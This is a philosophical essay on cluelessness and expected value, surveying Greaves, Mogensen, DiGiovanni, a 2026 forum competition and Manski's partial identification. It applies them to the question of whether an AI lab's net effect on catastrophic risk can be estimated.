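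Shiller thinks this goes too far if nature contains enough genuine chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the probability of drawing any particular card afterwards. Similarly, sparing Angie may have made Hitler himself more likely without changing the probability that the twentieth century would produce someone just like him. On this view, routine acts barely change the probability of large events such as a genocide. The argument depends on unsettled physics and on the assumption that the futures a routine act leaves open are like a random sample of those that were possible before it. That assumption seems reasonable for crossing a road, but much less so for founding an AI lab, which is a deliberate attempt to influence which futures remain.

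In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) argues that consequentialists have a worse problem than ignorance, because there may be no truth about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose you help an old lady instead of going to the pub. Had you gone to the pub, somebody would later have tossed a coin, but Hájek denies that there is any truth about how it would have landed. If he is right, there is also no truth about which children people would have conceived, or how good the rest of history would have been. He also imagines a psychopath who sets a doomsday device to go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die, only that they might, so a theory that evaluates acts only by what would happen can't explain what is wrong with this one. This is a good reason to define a lab's net effect as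 a change in the probability of catastrophe. The psychopath raises that probability by about 50 percentage points, whether or not there is a fact about how the coin would land.

### Mirror-image stories

Greaves accepts that we are clueless about which act will actually turn out better, but denies that this matters in cases like the old lady's. She argues that expected value should guide us, and that the remote effects in such cases cancel out in expectation.

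Take the possibility that helping the old lady leads, by some long chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, and that not helping her doesn't. For every story of this sort there is a counterpart, exactly as plausible, in which not helping her produces the dictator and helping her doesn't. If *p* is the probability of the original story, it is also the probability of its counterpart. Write *V*(D) for the value of a future with the dictator and *V*(N) for the value of one without. Together, the two stories contribute

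*p* × [*V*(D) − *V*(N)] + *p* × [*V*(N) − *V*(D)] = 0

to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. The same goes for every other pair of mirror-image stories, however much is at stake in them. All that remains is the foreseeable effect, which is that the old lady gets across the road. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

The argument works only if the two probabilities are equal, and our only basis for thinking they are is that we have no more reason to believe one story than the other. Greaves relies on a version of the principle of indifference, which is that you should give several mutually exclusive possibilities the same probability if your evidence gives you no more reason to believe any one of them than any other. For example, if all you know about a coin is that one side is heads and the other is tails, you should give heads a probability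 of one half.

Lenman and many philosophers of probability reject the principle because the probabilities it assigns depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/5 if you divide them into red, green, blue, yellow and some other colour.

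The principle can give conflicting answers even if we apply it only to natural ways of dividing up the possibilities, which might exclude both ways of dividing up the colours. Sometimes two ways are equally natural. Suppose you know only that a 60-kilometre drive took between one and two hours, so its average speed was between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour. If you spread the probability evenly over the time, the chance that the drive took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. Taking less than an hour and a half is the same as averaging more than 40 kilometres an hour, and if you spread the probability evenly over the speed, the chance of that is 2/3.

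Greaves replies that these puzzles refute the principle only if it is meant to apply in every case. A narrower version could still be true, and she thinks we rely on one all the time. For instance, statisticians analysing a medical trial commonly start from a "flat" prior, which spreads probability evenly before they see the data. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about which treatment is likely to work. Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the correct narrower principle, but she thinks we can recognise some cases where it holds, and that the old lady's is plainly one.

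Mason takes a similar but less optimistic line in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004). She argues that we can't defend the principle independently, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, argues that the reply to Lenman needs no such principle, because saving a child has an expected value of one life saved and our ignorance about the distant future gives us no reason against doing so.

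Cases like the book of unknown colour do not threaten Greaves's argument much, because each story about an act's unforeseeable effects has a mirror image in which the two acts are swapped. Dividing the possibilities more finely divides both stories in the same way. Red books and books of other colours have no such symmetry.

### Complex cluelessness

Not all remote effects come in such pairs. Greaves describes a different kind of case, complex cluelessness, in which three conditions hold for a pair of acts A and B:

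1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of B.
2. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of B would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of A.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out free insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have consistently ranked it near the top for good done per dollar. The standard calculation counted only the deaths the nets prevent among children under five, and that was enough for the high ranking. In slides for a talk on the subject, Greaves puts the cost at about $3,000 per life saved. If the child lives another 60 years, that is $50 per year of healthy life.

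But saving a child also affects other people. It adds one person to the population for about 60 years, and the child may grow up to have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children families choose to have, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Suppose the population ends up larger. Some people think the world is overpopulated, in which case the added people might do more harm than the saved life does good. Others think it is underpopulated, in which case the added people are a further benefit. Greaves thinks the first view can't be dismissed, callous as it may sound, but doesn't think anyone can be confident of it either.

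Population is only one of the indirect effects. Emily Clough, whom Greaves cites, worries that when foreigners pay for basic health services, governments feel less need to provide them and citizens stop demanding them. Greaves adds in her slides that saving lives might change people's wealth, and thereby the risk of human extinction. She thinks these effects together will almost certainly outweigh the 60 years of life that the charity evaluators count, but she doesn't know whether their combined effect is good or bad, even in expectation.

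The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the case looks symmetrical only if you describe it vaguely, as one with some reasons for and some against. The arguments that the world has too many people are about different things from the arguments that it has too few, and swapping the two acts doesn't turn one set into the other. No plausible principle requires a probability of 50 per cent for every claim with inconclusive arguments on both sides. If one did, you would have to be exactly as confident that the world is overpopulated as that it isn't, and new evidence that left the arguments inconclusive could never change that probability.

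According to Greaves, this kind of cluelessness also affects what people do. Hardly anyone refuses to help an old lady because doing so might lead to a dictator coming to power in the 22nd century. But many people who would like to give a large part of their income to charity give nothing, or much less than they otherwise would, because they aren't sure their money will do good in the long run.

### The line between simple and complex cases

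Even Greaves's example of a simple case, helping an old lady, may not be simple. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), imagines researchers finding that old ladies tell their grandchildren about kind strangers, and that children who hear such stories grow up to be more charitable. Some of those children might join the effective altruism movement, whose donations are Greaves's main example of complex cluelessness. Helping an old lady would then have the systematic effects found in complex cases. Yim concludes that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

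An online critic of Greaves made much the same point and extended it to the choice between helping the old lady on a Monday or a Tuesday. People use social media a little more on Tuesdays, so somebody is slightly more likely to post about the good deed and inspire others. The opposite story, in which seeing a kind act makes people think that bullying is normal, is not as plausible.

The best reply is to classify effects rather than acts, because a single act can have both effects that cancel out and effects that don't. Helping an old lady across the road may delay someone by a few seconds and so change which sperm fertilises an egg. That is a matter of simple cluelessness, and because the possible effects are symmetric, they cancel out of the expected value. What the old lady tells her grandchildren still counts towards the expected value, because there is a specific reason to expect it to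 matter in one direction.

This reply saves the distinction, but it weakens Greaves's case that everyday acts are unproblematic. Perhaps no act has only simple effects. The chain from one old lady to a generation of donors is long and unlikely, but so much might depend on it that we can't ignore it for that reason alone. The online critic would ignore it because anyone can invent such stories about any decision, and a person who tried to weigh them all would never do anything. That seems right about crossing the road, but it helps less with malaria nets, where the reasons on both sides are easy to find.

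### Whether complex cases are just ordinary uncertainty

One can also accept that the reasons conflict but deny that this calls for special treatment. Greaves describes a sceptic who holds that a rational person always has a definite probability for every claim. On this view, you look at the arguments about population, settle on a number by whatever means, and work out the expected value. Someone else may settle on a different number, but you can both still act on the consequences. The online critic agrees that expected value is the right approach in theory. He thinks uncertainty is always a matter of degree, and that we should use all the evidence while keeping track of how easily our estimates might change.

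Greaves points out that her three conditions also fit a government's decision to go to war or raise taxes for schools, and a person's decision to take a job, have a child or give up caffeine. Most people make such choices without being paralysed, which gives the sceptic some support. She allows that the sceptic may be right.

The trouble is that the answer can depend entirely on a number that the evidence doesn't supply. Suppose that saving a child is worth 60 years of healthy life directly, and that the indirect effects are worth either +600 or −600 years. If *q* is the probability that the indirect effects are good, the expected value in years is

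60 + 600*q* − 600(1 − *q*) = 1,200*q* − 540.

At *q* = 0.46 the donation is worth 12 years, and at *q* = 0.44 it is worth −12. Nobody could explain from the literature on population why the right figure is 0.46 instead of 0.44. The sceptic's method gives each reader a definite answer, but two readers with the same evidence can get opposite answers, and neither can show that the other has made a mistake.

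The sceptic can say that people have to choose anyway, and that a somewhat arbitrary number is better than none. Arbitrary choices are sometimes reasonable. In the philosophers' story, Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't choose between two options it knew were equally good, when it should have picked either. But a donor who picks 0.46 doesn't know that giving and not giving are equally good, and might be making a serious mistake in either direction. Greaves therefore explores the idea that a rational person in this position should have a set of probability distributions instead of one.

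The reply is more convincing for verdicts than for decisions. People can give up caffeine on a hunch, and their calm about doing so doesn't show that they had a justified estimate. But a claim that a charity does good in expectation is about what the evidence supports, and a hunch about the second decimal place can't support it.

### Sorting a lab's effects

A lab has simple unforeseeable effects as well as complex ones. Anthropic employs thousands of people, which changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. Somebody born because two of its employees met might cause a catastrophe in 2070. But without the company, those two would have worked elsewhere and met other people, and a child born as a result might have caused one instead. We have no reason to think either outcome more likely, so such effects add zero to the lab's expected net effect, even if they turn out to matter enormously.

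A lab that brings many safety researchers together may help them solve problems faster, or may lead them all to make the same mistake. There is a specific reason to expect each effect, and the reasons are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that the effects cancel out.

The lab's influence on its competitors meets all three of Greaves's conditions. Competitors copy its safety measures, which is a reason to expect less risk, but they also face pressure to hurry, which is a reason to expect more. Much of the evidence for copying comes from what companies have published, while much of the case for added pressure comes from commercial incentives, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The lab's influence on policy raises a similar problem, in which the risk of an AI takeover has to be weighed against the risk of a human power grab.

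Some effects are neither simple nor complex. Protection against model theft is an example, because only the size of its benefit is in dispute. Greaves would count this benefit as foreseeable, since her category of foreseeable effects includes any effect that we have clear overall reason to think more likely under one option than the other.

It would be a mistake to count the effect of competition as zero just because the arguments about it seem evenly balanced, since the principle of indifference fails in this kind of case. Counting it as zero could also let a tiny benefit from some other channel determine whether the estimated total effect is positive or negative.

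## The argument that no overall comparison is justified

Greaves left open what to do when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Some later writers have concluded from such cases that nobody is justified in thinking that any available action has better overall consequences than any other. If they are right, nobody can justifiably call an AI lab good or bad for the world overall.

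### Credal sets and maximality

The conclusion relies on representing a belief too vague for a single number as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. In the malaria example, the donation was worth 1,200*q* − 540 years of healthy life, where *q* was the probability that its indirect effects are good. Someone who can't justify a single figure for *q* might have a credal set containing many, but two are enough to show how it works. At *q* = 0.40 the donation is worth −60 years, and at *q* = 0.50 it is worth +60. Keeping the money is worth 0 either way.

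Maximality is the rule that one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the credal set. Donating has a lower expected value than keeping the money at 0.40 and a higher one at 0.50, so neither option is better. They are incomparable rather than equally good, because equality would require the same expected value under both distributions.

Two options may remain incomparable after a small improvement to one of them. Suppose the charity finds a way to add 10 years of healthy life per donation. The donation is now worth −50 or +70 years, which is still incomparable with keeping the money. If the two options had been equally good, the extra 10 years would have made donating better. In this case, donating becomes better only with an improvement of more than 60 years.

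Two options can have overlapping ranges and still be comparable, because maximality requires comparing them one distribution at a time. The improved donation's range (−50 to +70 years) overlaps with the original's (−60 to +60), but the improved donation is 10 years better under each distribution, so it is better under maximality.

### Two charities

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied this rule to charitable giving. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for roughly every $5,000 it receives, by one common estimate, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant an ill child's wish. Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of the effective altruism movement, has argued that the malaria charity is the better choice because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, thinks this may need the qualification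 "all else being equal". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. For someone who cares about the long run, the indirect effects of saving a child, such as those on population that Greaves described, matter far more than the direct benefit.
2. The evidence on these effects is thin and conflicting. Studies of how child mortality affects birth rates, for example, use different methods with different weaknesses. A reasonable person therefore has a credal set instead of one distribution.
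3. Under some distributions in that set, giving to the malaria charity has a lower expected value than giving to Make-A-Wish.
4. By maximality, giving to the malaria charity is not better.

This argument applies at least as much to efforts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Mogensen points out that we have no good evidence that attempts to shape the long-run future succeed, because their results take too long to observe.

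One critic objected that, by the same reasoning, a generous person might just as well support a "For Malaria Foundation" that spread the disease. The critic thought this so plainly false that some step in the reasoning must be wrong. A defender can answer that spreading malaria is wrong for reasons other than its total consequences, such as the duty not to kill children. This answer preserves the common-sense view that spreading malaria is wrong, but anyone who thinks it is also plainly worse for the world in the long run must reject one of the four steps. Mogensen claims only that the usual rankings of charities are in tension with assumptions that seem reasonable, and that no compelling theory of decision removes the tension.

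*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a largely sympathetic critique, objects that Mogensen introduces maximality without arguing that it is better than trusting one's intuition, and that he understates how uncertain we are by leaving out important considerations nobody has thought of yet.

### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni has built a more general argument around those missing considerations. He set it out in a series of posts in June 2025 and restated it a year later in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. It is about impartial altruism, which means caring equally about everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. The argument has three premises:

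- The normative premise: to be justified in preferring A to B on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of you, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- The conceptual premise: if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no good argument for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower, or equal. You shouldn't force yourself to pick a number, or even a best guess about which is better.
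- The empirical premise: our understanding of the consequences really is that coarse, for any two actions we might choose between.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. People can still act on honesty, compassion or care for those around them without judging the total consequences, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

Unawareness means having no conception, or only a coarse one, of some relevant possibilities. For example, the hypothesis that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended) takes over covers many different futures. In one, the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves humans 1 per cent of the reachable universe. Suppose the first future is worth 0 and the second 0.5. An AI takeover is then worth 0.1 under a distribution that gives the first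 a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and 0.4 under one that reverses those weights.

There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of, and the ones we have thought of may be a biased sample. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, suggests that people who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, while cautious people may notice more ways for a plan to go wrong. What people happen to read and whom they talk to also affect which possibilities they notice. He claims that we don't know how to correct for these biases, not that they favour either side on balance.

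### A safety programme with invented numbers

To show what this does to a concrete plan, DiGiovanni models a programme of AI safety research. In the model, the value of the future depends on whose values end up in permanent control. This might be a rogue AI, relatively benevolent humans or relatively malevolent humans, and a last category covers everything else. The programme changes only the probabilities of these outcomes, so the change in value is the sum, over the four outcomes, of

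(change in the outcome's probability) × (value of the outcome).

Here a plus means a better future, the reverse of the sign convention for a lab's net effect on risk.

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
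| Anything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The programme might therefore cut the chance of rogue takeover by 2 percentage points or raise it by 1. It could raise the chance by speeding up AI development, making companies complacent, or drawing people away from more useful safety work. DiGiovanni says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

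He uses the model to distinguish two things a plan needs. Outcome robustness means that moving the target in the intended direction would make the world better. Implementation robustness means that the plan moves the target that way without side effects that outweigh the benefit. A programme to prevent rogue takeover lacks outcome robustness if a future run by humans might be no better than one run by AI. It lacks implementation robustness if it might make a takeover more likely, or prevent one but make a terrible war more likely.

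In his worked examples, failing either test can reverse the sign:

| What differs between the two cases | Total in the first case | Total in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent humans is worth 2.0, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The programme lowers the chance of rogue takeover by 0.5 points, or raises it by 0.5 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| A benevolent future becomes 0.2 points more likely, or only 0.04, with the rest going to "anything else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

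The first pair tests outcome robustness. The programme lowers the probability of rogue AI, which is worth 0.7 here, by 2 percentage points. It adds 1 point to benevolent humans, 0.9 points to "anything else" (worth 0) and 0.1 points to malevolent humans (worth −0.2). If the benevolent future is worth 2.0, the change in expected value is −0.014 + 0.020 − 0.0002 = +0.0058. If it is worth 0.2, the middle term falls to 0.002 and the total to −0.0122.

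The model can't establish that the sign of safety work is indeterminate, because DiGiovanni chose ranges wide enough to contain both signs. It does show that critics need to give a reason to narrow those ranges. They could start with his simplifying assumption that the values of the different outcomes vary independently. The −0.0122 figure depends on valuing a future under benevolent humans at 0.2 and one under a rogue AI at 0.7. Both values lie within his ranges, but a good argument that benevolent humans would do at least as well as a rogue AI could rule out the combination.

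### The 2026 competition

In the summer of 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, offered prize money for refutations of the argument and published selected entries during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). It received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key points in the original series. They said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award a further prize of up to $50,000. All three had helped develop the argument, so their verdict is weak evidence that it withstood the criticism.

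The winner, Elliott Thornley, accepted sets of expected values but argued that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Suppose there are three actions and two probability distributions. A has an expected value of +10 under the first distribution and −10 under the second, B has −10 and +10, and C has −1 under both. No two of these actions are comparable. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 under both distributions, which is better than C. So someone with this credal set is justified in preferring the coin toss to C on impartial grounds, which contradicts the claim that no such preference is ever justified.

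One judge admired the argument but doubted that people can tell which actions are like C. He also thought that being best under a single distribution was very weak support for an action. In his example, which Aldred and Tremlett report, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab might be best under one distribution and terrible under another, where it would be best to leave and campaign for a pause. Thornley's method may therefore eliminate some bad options, but it can't determine whether the world is better with or without a particular lab, because that comparison is like the one between A and B.

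### Money pumps and sealed envelopes

Some critics think incomparability leads to irrational choices. Suppose a person holds the improved malaria donation, worth −50 or +70 years. A trader offers to swap it for keeping the money, and then to swap the money for the original donation, worth −60 or +60. The options in each swap are incomparable, so the person may accept both, ending up with a donation 10 years worse than the one they started with under every distribution. Philosophers call this a money pump because a trader could charge for each round.

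The person can avoid the loss by remembering the first swap and refusing the second. The money pump argument rules this out by assuming that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, not on those already given up. DiGiovanni finds that assumption much less plausible than his normative premise. A money pump is also a problem for a series of choices, so it gives little help to someone who wants to know whether malaria nets do more good than harm.

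A puzzle that Caspar Hare described in 2010 is harder to dismiss. In a version with the same numbers, a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the original donation, and the other is empty. Somebody then adds a bonus worth 10 years to the left envelope. At *q* = 0.40, the left envelope is worth −20 years on average and the right one −30. At *q* = 0.50, they are worth 40 and 30. The left envelope is better under both distributions, so you should take it. But you also know that if you could see inside, you would find the two incomparable wherever the donation was, and so would have no preference.

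It seems plausible that people should defer to their better-informed selves, and someone who can compare every pair of options never faces this conflict. Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears have used related considerations to prove formally that incomparability conflicts with other attractive principles. DiGiovanni replies that such principles are not about the consequences of A or B, so they give nobody an impartial reason to choose either. That is true, but the puzzle was meant to show that having no preference is itself a defect, and his reply doesn't remove it. The reply is also a little awkward for him because his normative premise appeals to an idealised self, though he has since written that the argument doesn't strictly depend on deferring to one.

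One competition entry pointed out that people often defer to experts in a different way. If a researcher you have good reason to trust has studied two programmes and reports that one has better expected consequences, her report is evidence about the programmes, even if you can't follow her reasoning. This seems right, and it is compatible with the normative premise. But someone must first have reached a justified verdict, and on DiGiovanni's view no expert can reach one about the total consequences of our actions.

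### Best guesses

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill deny that unawareness is a new kind of problem, because people who are merely uncertain also lack information about what will happen and still make trade-offs between the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can specify the outcomes we are trading off, whereas under unawareness we can't. For example, you can be unsure whether a horse will win and still know exactly what winning would be, but if you don't know whether a misaligned AI will take over, you also have only a vague idea of what a takeover would involve.

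This shows why a precise value for a coarse outcome is hard to justify, but not why people should refuse to estimate one. People often estimate the value of something coarse, such as a year in a foreign country, by imagining a few versions of it. DiGiovanni objects that different versions and weights are equally reasonable and give different answers. Averaging the answers doesn't help, because the weights in the average would also have to be justified. He admits that the ends of his own ranges are arbitrary too, but he thinks an arbitrary range involves less false precision than an arbitrary number.

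However, maximality makes those arbitrary ends matter a great deal. If a thousand distributions favour A and one favours B, the verdict is the same as if they had split evenly. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the competition, proposed that one option can be preferable to another by degrees, so that a single distribution favouring B would weaken the case for A but not defeat it. Aldred and Tremlett quote a judge's worry that the edges of a credal set are too fuzzy for the degrees to mean much. The worry is reasonable, but fuzzy edges are at least as bad for maximality, because the whole verdict can depend on whether one distribution belongs in the set.

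Gregory Lewis defends best guesses by citing skilled forecasters, who make quick estimates about wars and elections without modelling every cause and still do better than chance. Lewis thinks our guesses about which actions are better should also do slightly better than chance, since the mental process is similar. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has ever checked an intuition about an action's total consequences. Such an intuition might track something other than the truth, and we would still have to weigh it against explicit models that support opposite conclusions.

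Even if Lewis is right about the track record, being right slightly more than half the time isn't enough, because the forecasters' errors could fall in the cases with the highest stakes. Similarly, a lab that will probably reduce risk can still raise it in expectation if the harm it might do is large enough. The forecasters would also need a record of judging the stakes well, and yes-or-no predictions don't test that.

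Lewis and others also argue that people who use precise numbers make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question, because measuring who decides better requires choosing test problems and how to weight them. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) tried to move beyond intuitions by simulating agents that use precise numbers and agents that don't. Simulations can show how a rule behaves, but they can't entirely avoid DiGiovanni's objection, because the programmer has to choose the world the agents face.

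### How much we don't know

The empirical premise would fail if the effects we are unaware of cancelled out. MacAskill has said that effects on who will be born, which are a matter of simple cluelessness, do cancel out. Nate Soares similarly argues that wholly unforeseen events shouldn't change your estimate of how likely an outcome is if you have no reason to think they will make it more or less likely.

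DiGiovanni denies that this reasoning covers everything we are unaware of. Not knowing the direction of the unknown effects doesn't mean that they are balanced. If you discover a new way for your plan to backfire, you should also revise your beliefs about the dangers you haven't discovered, and the unknown effects no longer look balanced. A commenter called this great news, since we then have information about the direction of our errors and can correct for them. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests several directions at once and that nobody knows how to combine them.

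His point about new discoveries is weaker than it looks. If you expect a future discovery to be equally likely to be good or bad news, and equally large either way, your present estimate can be balanced even though any actual discovery will upset it. The argument is stronger for people who have already made some discoveries, such as anyone assessing an AI lab. They already know specific ways safety work can backfire, and have no obvious reason to think the ones still unknown are balanced around their current estimate.

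Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions have the same features. People deciding whether to change jobs have no precise model of what will happen and haven't thought of everything, but they aren't clueless. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. He thinks we stop being able to compare two options when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. We understand well enough what eating a sandwich does, and we have eaten many without harm, but we lack that understanding and record of success for an action's total consequences.

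He thinks our record is instead one of discovering that plans that seemed good may have been bad. People who raised the alarm about advanced AI may have helped to inspire the founding of the labs they now worry about. Campaigners who tell the public that farm animals are intelligent may lead people to eat a larger number of smaller animals. A commenter questioned whether such cases are real reversals. The commenter doubted that the people who first raised the alarm about AI were ever confident that doing so would help, and asked for an example in which a narrow estimate on one side of zero had moved to a narrow estimate on the other. Without good examples, the record shows that people are often unsure, which is less damaging than if they were often confidently wrong.

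There must also be some point at which comparisons become unjustified. A competition entry illustrated this with a train ride. At the first station, the passenger decides whether to press a button that would certainly wipe out humanity. The choices then become less clear-cut. The passenger decides whether to stop a malicious superintelligence that would probably wipe out humanity, and then whether to stop nuclear-armed leaders who probably wouldn't. Much further along, the choice is whether to persuade a government to take nuclear risk more seriously. Almost anyone who thinks extinction is bad can make a justified choice at the first station. The author, who sympathises with DiGiovanni, doubted that anyone could say exactly where justified choices end. A fuzzy boundary doesn't in itself defeat the argument, because most useful distinctions have one. But DiGiovanni needs the boundary to fall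 before every decision that real people face, and he has argued for that mainly by example.

### Whether learning is worthwhile

Several critics found it hard to believe that even learning more could be no better than doing nothing. A well-informed person can still choose whatever an ignorant one would have chosen, so it seems that information can only help. One entrant used this to argue for an exception to DiGiovanni's conclusion. Someone who gathers information before choosing between A and B, instead of committing to A now, will choose an option that looks at least as good as A, whatever they learn. The entrant added that gathering the information must leave A available and must not have large consequences of its own.

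DiGiovanni answers that real learning rarely meets the second condition. Someone who spends free time looking for a robustly good project may end up trying something worse than they would otherwise have done. Someone who saves money for a better opportunity may inspire others to save money that would have gone to an urgent cause. Another critic replied that learning seems to work in broadly similar ways in many fields, and that it is unclear why impartial altruism should be an exception. Some stranger results favour DiGiovanni, since new information can widen a credal set and some people with credal sets would pay not to receive it. Still, it is hard to believe that spending an afternoon reading about whether a plan might backfire is no better, in expectation, than doing nothing.

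An AI lab is different because much of its learning has large consequences. Anthropic argues that it has to build some of the most advanced models to study them, and building them adds to competition. The argument for free information therefore doesn't show that a lab should exist to find out whether labs are dangerous. It better supports studying models that already exist, or asking outside evaluators to publish what they find.

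### From total value to the probability of catastrophe

DiGiovanni's conclusion is about the total value of the future, including for beings in other parts of the universe. A lab's effect on the probability of catastrophe is a much narrower question, and a lack of outcome robustness is mostly not a problem for it. One can estimate whether a lab makes an AI takeover more likely without deciding whether a future run by humans would be better than one run by AI. People might still disagree about whether some futures count as catastrophes, such as one in which AI rules and humans live comfortably under it, or one in which a few people rule everyone else. But one can settle that by choosing a definition.

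The difference shows up in DiGiovanni's examples. In the case with a total of −0.0122, the programme makes rogue takeover 2 percentage points less likely, malevolent rule 0.1 points more likely and "anything else" 0.9 points more likely. Even if all the additional futures were catastrophes, the probability of catastrophe would fall by 1 point. In the case with a total of −0.0003, rogue takeover becomes 0.2 points less likely and "anything else" 0.16 points more likely, so the probability of catastrophe falls by at least 0.04 points. The probability of catastrophe could rise in only one of his three negative results, the one in which the programme makes rogue takeover more likely.

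A lack of implementation robustness is as serious for the narrow question as for the broad one. The change in the chance of rogue takeover ranges from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 1, so its direction is uncertain even before anyone puts a value on the outcome. Within the same ranges, a programme could also cut the chance of rogue takeover by 0.2 points but, as a side effect, raise the chance of a war that kills everyone by 1 point, which would add 0.8 points to the probability of catastrophe. A lab could do harm in these ways if it makes its rivals hurry or reassures governments that the problem is under control.

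But researchers have better evidence about implementation than about the far future, such as how civilisations behave after colonising space. They know a good deal about how companies respond to competition and regulation, and they can observe whether rivals shorten their safety tests after a competitor's launch or adopt its safeguards. DiGiovanni would answer that even the near future may be unfamiliar, because AI could cause a century's worth of change within a few years. That is a good reason for wide ranges, but it doesn't show that every range must include zero. Whether a particular lab's range does depends on the size of its effects through each channel.

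## Calculating the best and worst cases

The best and worst cases are the lowest and highest net effects on risk that a stated set of assumptions allows. These two figures are the bounds of the lab's range, which includes zero if the lab would lower the risk in the best case and raise it in the worst. Calculating the bounds requires estimates of how small or large each effect could be, but no probabilities, which is useful when nobody can defend a probability.

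### What the data imply on their own

The economist Charles Manski has worked since the late 1980s on what data can show when researchers make only weak assumptions. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of 100 patients are alive a year after treatment. It traces 80 of them and finds that 60 are alive. The survival rate is then between 60 per cent, if the missing 20 have all died, and 80 per cent, if they are all alive. Researchers often assume that missing patients are like the rest, which gives 75 per cent, but that estimate would be much too high if the hospital lost touch with people because they had died. A larger study would not narrow the range if it also lost a fifth of its patients.

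In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls a quantity "partially identified" when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. He recommends starting with assumptions that almost everyone accepts, then adding stronger ones to see how much each narrows the range. But conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

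Comparing the actual world with a counterfactual one is also a missing-data problem, and for an AI lab a great deal of the data is missing. Suppose we knew that the probability of catastrophe with the lab is 10 per cent. If we assume nothing about the world in which nobody founded it, the probability there could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the lab's net effect could be anything from −90 to +10 percentage points. Without assumptions, the range for any lab would include zero.

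### An example from criminal justice

Economists have argued for decades about whether the death penalty deters murder. Manski and Pepper (2011), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, show how the answer depends on the assumptions. They use American data from 1975, when no state could legally execute anyone, and 1977, when 32 states with 70 per cent of the population had death penalty laws. Those 32 states had 10.3 murders per 100,000 people in 1975 and 9.7 in 1977. In the other states, the rate fell from 8.0 to 6.9.

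These four numbers support three different estimates of the law's effect. The murder rate fell by 0.6 per 100,000 in the states that adopted the law, which suggests that it deters murder. But in 1977 those states had 2.8 more murders per 100,000 than the others, which suggests the opposite. And the rate fell by 1.1 in the states without the law, so the decline in the adopting states was 0.5 smaller. Each estimate is correct under some assumption about what the murder rate would have been without the law, and Manski and Pepper doubt all of those assumptions.

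They start instead from the assumption that the unobserved average murder rates can't exceed 35 per 100,000, since no state's actual rate in either year was above 32.8. If every state had had the death penalty in 1977, the national rate would have been

0.7 × 9.7 + 0.3 × (0 to 35) = 6.8 to 17.3.

If no state had had it, the rate would have been

0.3 × 6.9 + 0.7 × (0 to 35) = 2.1 to 26.6.

The effect of the law is the difference, which is between −19.8 (6.8 − 26.6) and +15.2 (17.3 − 2.1). The next step is to add assumptions.

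| Assumptions | Effect on murders per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Unobserved average rates are at most 35 | −19.8 to +15.2 |
| Also, the law would have had the same effect in 1975 as in 1977 | −9.6 to +15.2 |
| Also, the underlying national rate changed by between −5 and +3 | −5.8 to +12.7 |
| Also, the underlying national rate did not change at all | −2.8 to +7.7 |
| Also, unobserved average rates are between 2 and 15 | −2.2 to +1.7 |

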